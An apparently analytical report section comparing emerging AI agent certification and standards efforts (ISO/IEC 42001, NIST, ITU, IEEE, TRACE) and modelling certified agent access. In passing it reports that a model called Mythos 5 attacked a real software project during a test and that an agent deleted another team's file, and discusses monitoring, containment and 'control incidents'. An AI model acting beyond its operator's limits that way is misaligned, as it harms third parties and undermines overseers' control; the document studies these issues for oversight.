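Ohio and Texas leave more to the courts. Most of the frameworks that Ohio names come from public bodies or standards organisations, not from the firms that rely on the defence. A judge must still decide whether a firm reasonably conformed, and could ask for logs and test results or be satisfied with written policies. Edelman's work suggests that courts will accept such policies more readily as they become more familiar. The Texas rule also accepts other recognised frameworks, so a company might argue that a widely used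 private standard such as AIUC-1 qualifies. If a court agreed mainly because many firms held the certificate, that would fit Edelman's prediction.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, fits the theory best. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had created their own frameworks in 2023 and 2024, before any American law required one. The state can now penalise developers that break their promises, which improves on a voluntary pledge. But developers still decide much of what they promise, and may promise less now that they can be penalised for breaking a promise.

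### Certification as a right of entry

A certificate could also determine which websites an agent may use. An online shop may want to block an agent that logs in to a customer's account and buys something at the customer's request, either to prevent fraud or because an agent ignores the shop's advertisements. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent of this kind in November 2025.

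*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a dispute between a user, an agent provider and a platform over automated use of the user's account. Each can invest in making that use work well, but must do so before they bargain over the gains. If the platform can block any agent, it can wait until the others have invested and then demand a large share. The others foresee this and invest too little. If users have an absolute right to send an agent, that problem shrinks, but the provider has little reason to prevent harm to the platform or other people.

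Zhang and Xu's third option is to give certified agents protected access. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it was automated, but could still block agents that had no certificate or broke the rules. The requirements include proof that the user gave permission, a way to withdraw it, limits on how often the agent sends requests, and records that others can audit.

An invented example shows how the model works. Suppose the three parties can create a gain of 90 together, but the provider must first spend 32 to adapt its agent. The agent could also cause harm of 20 to other people, and the provider can prevent this by spending another 5. Zhang and Xu divide the gain using the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. If the platform can block the agent, no deal is possible without all three,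 and each gets 30. The provider would lose 2, so it doesn't invest.

Now suppose the user has a right to send the agent, and that the user and provider can create 60 without the platform's help. The platform then adds 30 if it joins last, which happens in a third of the possible orders, and nothing otherwise, so its share falls to 10. The user and provider get 40 each.

| Who controls access | Provider's share | Provider's spending | Harm to others | Total gain after costs and harm |
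|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User | 40 | 32 | 20 | 38 |
| Certification scheme | 40 | 37 | 0 | 53 |

Certification gives the best result here because the provider has to prevent the harm to get access. Zhang and Xu's simulations favour it for similar reasons, but they are illustrations and do not estimate what would happen on any real platform. In the model, platform control can be better where privacy or harm to other people matters most.

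The result depends heavily on the criteria. In the example, the provider can afford at most 8 for precautions and certification combined. If meeting the criteria costs more than that, the provider stays out, and the platform gets the same result as if it could block every agent. A large platform would have a strong reason to join the committee and argue for expensive requirements, which it could easily present as concern for safety. Established agent providers might support those requirements, since they could spread the cost over more customers. If the criteria are too lax, the scheme forces platforms to admit agents that can harm people.

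## Agent standards being drafted by public and international bodies

A website that wants to admit only certified agents can already require AIUC-1 certification. In 2026 several public and international bodies began drafting standards for agents, which could correct, replace or copy the private criteria. Most of this work is at an early stage. Many large AI companies are already certified under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages AI but does not include tests of how its agents behave.

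### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC, published the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. According to CEPA, a think tank, certified companies include AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM, though at least three of them certified only parts of their AI operations.

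An annex lists 38 controls, and the company has to justify leaving any of them out. To check how the company manages an agent that issues refunds, an auditor might read the risk assessment, interview the manager responsible and ask what happened after the last wrong refund. The auditor does not have to test the agent with prompt injections. Anthropic had held its certificate for about 18 months when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's test. The certificate never covered how a model behaves, so the attack does not make the certificate wrong.

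Such an audit still has some value, because a company that records incidents and puts someone in charge of them will probably fix a bad agent sooner than one that doesn't. But the same certificate can cover a company's safest agent and its riskiest, so a buyer learns little about either.

AWS and Anthropic received their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, was published in 2025. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, such as what auditors must know about it, to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. In January 2026, the UK's national accreditation body accredited BSI, the first certification body it had approved for ISO/IEC 42001. Auditors who understand AI should ask better questions, but their audits still assess a management system.

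ISO reviews each of its standards at least every five years, and national standards bodies vote on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. ISO/IEC 42001 is due for review by December 2028. If the bodies vote to revise it and the work takes three years, a new version would appear around the end of 2031. Companies had three years to move to the latest version of ISO 27001, and the same transition period here would keep certificates under the 2023 text valid until the end of 2034. The national bodies can start a revision or amend the text sooner, but they do not appear to have amended it so far.

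Eleven years would be far too long to leave a list of known attacks unrevised, and AIUC revises its standard quarterly. Such a gap is more tolerable for a rule that somebody must be responsible for AI. The greater risk is that buyers take the certificate as evidence about the agents themselves, and so have less reason to ask for a test.

### NIST's security and identity work

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 to support industry-led standards, encourage open protocols and fund research into agent security and identity (*AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). NIST will write voluntary guidelines and will not certify anyone. Another aim of the initiative is to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", which could make other countries slower to adopt the results.

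The month before, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had requested information on agent security, with replies due by 9 March. *NIST Is Running a Design Review on Agent*, a summary by the software vendor TinyFish, lists some of the questions. NIST asked how to test whether an agent stays within its authorised scope, how to undo its actions, and which kinds of human oversight work in practice. It also asked for measurements and data, which most writers of first criteria have not done, though Bill Burr did look for data on passwords in 2004 and found none.

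One industry coalition told NIST in comments on agentic AI that it should write standards early and revise them often, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. The British government took roughly this approach with Cyber Essentials once it had settled into yearly revisions.

In October the same NIST centre, now with "super intelligence" in its name instead of "AI", published ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA, the US cyber defence agency. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It covers monitoring agents, shutting down unwanted activity, checking containment before a restart, and notifying the government.

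The document also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. Actions directed by an attacker do not count, so a successful prompt injection would not qualify, but Mythos 5's attack would. The distinction is useful because the two failures need different remedies. The NSA's involvement may worry anyone who remembers Dual_EC, but outsiders can judge a list of practices by reading it, which they could not do with that standard's constant Q.

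NIST's identity project is separate and less advanced. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper in February on how to identify agents and control their access. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*), and NIST plans a project to demonstrate the methods. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* links to a summary of the responses and invites further comments on a rolling basis. As of mid-November, NIST had not yet published the project description.

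*Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that NIST's project does not aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions might. NIST has sensibly started with agents that a company runs on its own systems, where the company can set the rules. But the project does not yet address the case of an online shop deciding whether to admit a stranger's purchasing agent.

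NIST's guidelines may become hard to avoid even though they are voluntary. Nemko Digital's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) notes that NIST's AI risk framework appeared in executive orders, state laws and federal procurement rules within 18 months of its release. Nemko sells compliance advice and gains from making this sound urgent, but the Texas law shows that voluntary NIST guidance can end up in law.

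### The ITU and IEEE

On 9 July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's digital agency, announced a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. The group's planned outputs include common definitions, designs for identity systems, and "security criteria and benchmarks for the continuous assessment of AI agents". The benchmarks could eventually fill the largest gap in existing certificates.

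Agent standards from public and international bodies will take a while. *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the ITU uses focus groups to gather experts before any formal standard exists. Its focus group on AI agents planned to hold its first meeting in Paris in November. The group reports to Study Group 17, the ITU's committee for security standards, and the ITU's members would then have to approve any standard based on its work. The vocabulary is also unsettled, and in 2025 the ITU asked another group to discuss what "trust" means in telecommunications.

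Definitions of an agent already differ. ITU's *Update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous software that interprets goals, "formulates intent" and executes actions for users. According to TinyFish, NIST's request for information covered only systems whose actions change something outside themselves. Software that reads documents and writes a summary might therefore meet ITU's definition but not NIST's. A firm certified under both definitions would need to know which of its products each certificate covered.

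IEEE, the engineers' professional association, is further along with P8000.1, a standard for AI systems in general. The working group approved its first draft on 22 April 2026. IEEE describes a method that gives a system seven scores, including ones for transparency, technical robustness and safety, and human agency and oversight. It intends the method to be the basis for a rating service and a certification programme.

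Separate scores are better than one total because they keep good documentation from making up for poor security. However, assessors can select criteria to suit regional norms, legal systems and cultural values, so two systems with the same safety score may have met different criteria. Buyers would need to see which criteria were used as well as the score.

The project belongs to an IEEE programme in which each organisation has one vote, whatever its size. A charity or university still has to join and pay for someone's time to take part. Under IEEE's general rules, at least three-quarters of the ballots must be returned and at least three-quarters of the votes must be in favour for a standard to pass. IEEE must then revise or reaffirm the standard within ten years.

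### TRACE and the Cloud Security Alliance

TRACE is a specification for recording evidence of what an agent ran. It does not set criteria for good behaviour. The security company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute in Abu Dhabi, and introduced it in June 2026. In August, the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, took over its governance. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, hosts the technical work.

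TRACE relies on chips that can measure the software they load and sign the result with a secret key. An auditor can check the signature without trusting the company that ran the agent. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) explains that the record links the software to the policies applied, the kinds of data involved and the tools used. A certifier could use the record to confirm that a customer is using the same model the testers examined, which AIUC-1 cannot guarantee between quarterly tests.

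OPAQUE's chief executive overstates what TRACE can do in claiming that its widespread use would let people limit what agents may do and "prove what they actually did". A TRACE record could show that the agent in Gray Swan's test ran approved software under an approved policy when it deleted another team's file, but not that the other team still needed the file.

The signatures can also fail. TEE.fail, an attack published by academic researchers in October 2025, used cheap equipment to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems. The attack requires physical access to the server, and a company that runs its own agent has that access. TRACE is therefore more convincing when someone else, such as a large cloud provider, owns the machine.

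TRACE's software library had almost 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks. Automated systems can download a library many times a day, so the total shows interest but doesn't measure how many companies use it.

The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop AIUC-1, is drafting its own agent certification. It already runs STAR, a public register of security assessments that it extended to AI in October 2025. At the second level of STAR for AI, a company combines an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with a scored questionnaire about its controls. If the agent certification follows the same pattern, it will add detail about security but keep the main gap in ISO/IEC 42001, which doesn't require tests of the agent. The alliance could avoid this by requiring those tests, as AIUC-1 does.

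### How the drafting rules compare

| Effort | What it standardises | Status in early December 2026 | Who decides | Certificate | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | Published in 2023 | National standards bodies vote | Yes, from separate certification bodies | Review at least every five years |
| NIST's security work | Security and incident handling | Voluntary practices published | NIST and partner agencies, with no outside vote | No | When the agencies choose |
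| NIST's identity project | Identity and access | Concept paper, with comments open | NIST, after public comment | No | Rolling releases and comments |
| ITU focus group | Identity, trust and security criteria | Newly formed | ITU members approve any later standard | None announced | Not yet set |
| IEEE P8000.1 | Scores for technical and social properties | First draft approved by the working group | Organisations vote, one vote each | Planned | Within ten years |
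| Cloud Security Alliance | Security controls for agents | Draft | Unclear | Planned | Unclear |
| TRACE | Evidence of what an agent ran | Specification available | Linux Foundation governs, but voting rules are unclear | None announced | Unclear |

ISO and IEEE have the clearest voting rules and the longest intervals between revisions. NIST can move faster because it does not need a vote, but nobody outside can force it to act. It took almost seven years to change its password advice after the North Carolina study. TRACE and the Cloud Security Alliance could both attract users before their rules on voting and revision are clear, so those rules deserve as much attention as the technical text.

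### Agent identity in three documents

Nearly every one of these bodies says agents need an identity, but they disagree about what the identity should belong to.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system operating it. At present, many people give an agent their own password. If Alice does this, the log shows that she moved the money even when the agent did it.

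The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) ties a short-lived identity to the agent's code and model. By contrast, in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the head of the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, calls for "durable" proof of what the agent is and who deployed it. The paper also calls for every action to be traceable to a person who can withdraw permission.

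Suppose a travel company replaces the model behind its booking agent. If identity depends on the model, the agent needs a new identity, and any certificate attached to the old one stops applying. If identity depends mainly on who deployed the agent, the agent could keep both its identity and its certificate. The first rule is safer, but every improvement would need new approval, as fixes do under FIPS 140. The second is convenient, but it would let a certificate stay valid after the model that was certified has been replaced.

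A compromise would be to give the deployer a lasting identity and each version a temporary one, and to attach the certificate to the version. All the documents could support this, but a standard that requires only "a unique identity" for agents would leave the choice to each vendor.

NIST also wants agents' credentials to expire quickly, although it has just prohibited regular password changes for people. The two policies are consistent because a computer can issue a new random credential every few minutes, much like the machine-generated passwords that Brand and Makey had in mind.

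Knowing an agent's identity does not settle whether it should act. ITU says the question is also "whether, and under what conditions, that entity should be trusted to act". Several readers raised a similar objection in comments on NIST's post. One wrote that an agent can have a known identity and valid permission for each step and still drift from what the user originally authorised.

### Agreement on evidence or borrowed categories

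The bodies have decent evidence for their shared positions on access and credentials. NIST traces many serious security incidents to stolen or misused long-lived credentials, and its identity project plans to reuse login protocols that have worked at a very large scale. This evidence comes from ordinary software and human users, but a stolen credential works the same way whether a person, a program or an agent was using it.

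The case for IEEE's categories is weaker. The seven principles in its 2026 draft are the same ones that an expert group advising the European Commission published in 2019, before companies were using today's kind of agents. Repeating them adds no evidence that these are the seven things to measure, or that anyone can score them reliably, though the list may still be a good one.

Human oversight is on IEEE's list, in the EU's AI Act and in the ITU group's plans, but a scheme that awarded points for every approval step could give the highest score to the agent with the worst oversight. NIST warns that users whose agent keeps asking for permission learn to click "allow" without reading. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending people login requests until they approve one. At ten seconds each, 200 requests a day would take more than half an hour, and few users would give the last one much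 thought.

The Singapore meeting of May 2026 produced ten principles for managing agents, including traceable identity and human oversight. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew them from research, government frameworks and the practices of leading developers, and note that the evidence behind them varies in maturity. They consider the evidence on multi-agent systems among the least developed. If a certifier listed all ten principles as equals, its criteria would not show these differences in evidence.

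Borrowing from existing standards can also be useful. The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA refer throughout to NIST's cybersecurity framework and share its "detect", "respond" and "recover" stages, so a company's security staff can follow them without learning a new system. The agencies also added the control incident, a failure that older security categories did not describe well. A new standard should be able to reuse an existing framework and add categories where the old ones are inadequate.

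The bodies are not fully independent. The Cloud Security Alliance worked on AIUC-1, and the Coalition for Secure AI wrote an identity document and now hosts TRACE. When these texts agree, a buyer should not count each as a separate confirmation.

### When competing standards help

Having several certification schemes can make it easier or harder for an unsafe agent to meet a buyer's requirements, depending on which certificates the buyer accepts. Suppose, for illustration, that an unsafe agent has a 20% chance of passing each of five schemes, and the results are independent. If a buyer accepts any of the five certificates, the agent's maker can apply for all of them and has a 67% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). If the buyer requires one particular certificate, the chance is 20%. If the buyer requires two particular certificates, it is 4%.

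A second certificate adds protection only if the two schemes make different mistakes. If both use the same attacks and the same grader, an agent that fools one will fool the other, and the chance of passing both stays at 20%. Buyers would then pay for a second certificate that gives them no extra protection. This is the strongest reason for standards bodies to develop some of their tests separately, even though it takes extra work.

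CEPA expects companies to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001 and the new European standard, but warns that small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors. If these vendors choose the cheapest certificate a customer will accept, competition will reward the easiest scheme, as it apparently did with some SOC 2 reports.

Sharing evidence instead of criteria could reduce both problems. If every certifier accepted the same kind of signed record, a firm could collect its evidence once, and certifiers could still apply different tests and pass marks. Shared records would also make it easier to leave a bad standard. In the earlier switching example, moving to a better certificate cost each buyer 2 and became worthwhile once 37.5% of the others had moved. If shared records cut that cost to 0.5, the threshold would fall to about 19%.

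TRACE could provide such records, but its sponsors include companies that sell the chips it needs. If certifiers accepted only TRACE, certified firms could replace their certificates more easily but would find it harder to replace their hardware.
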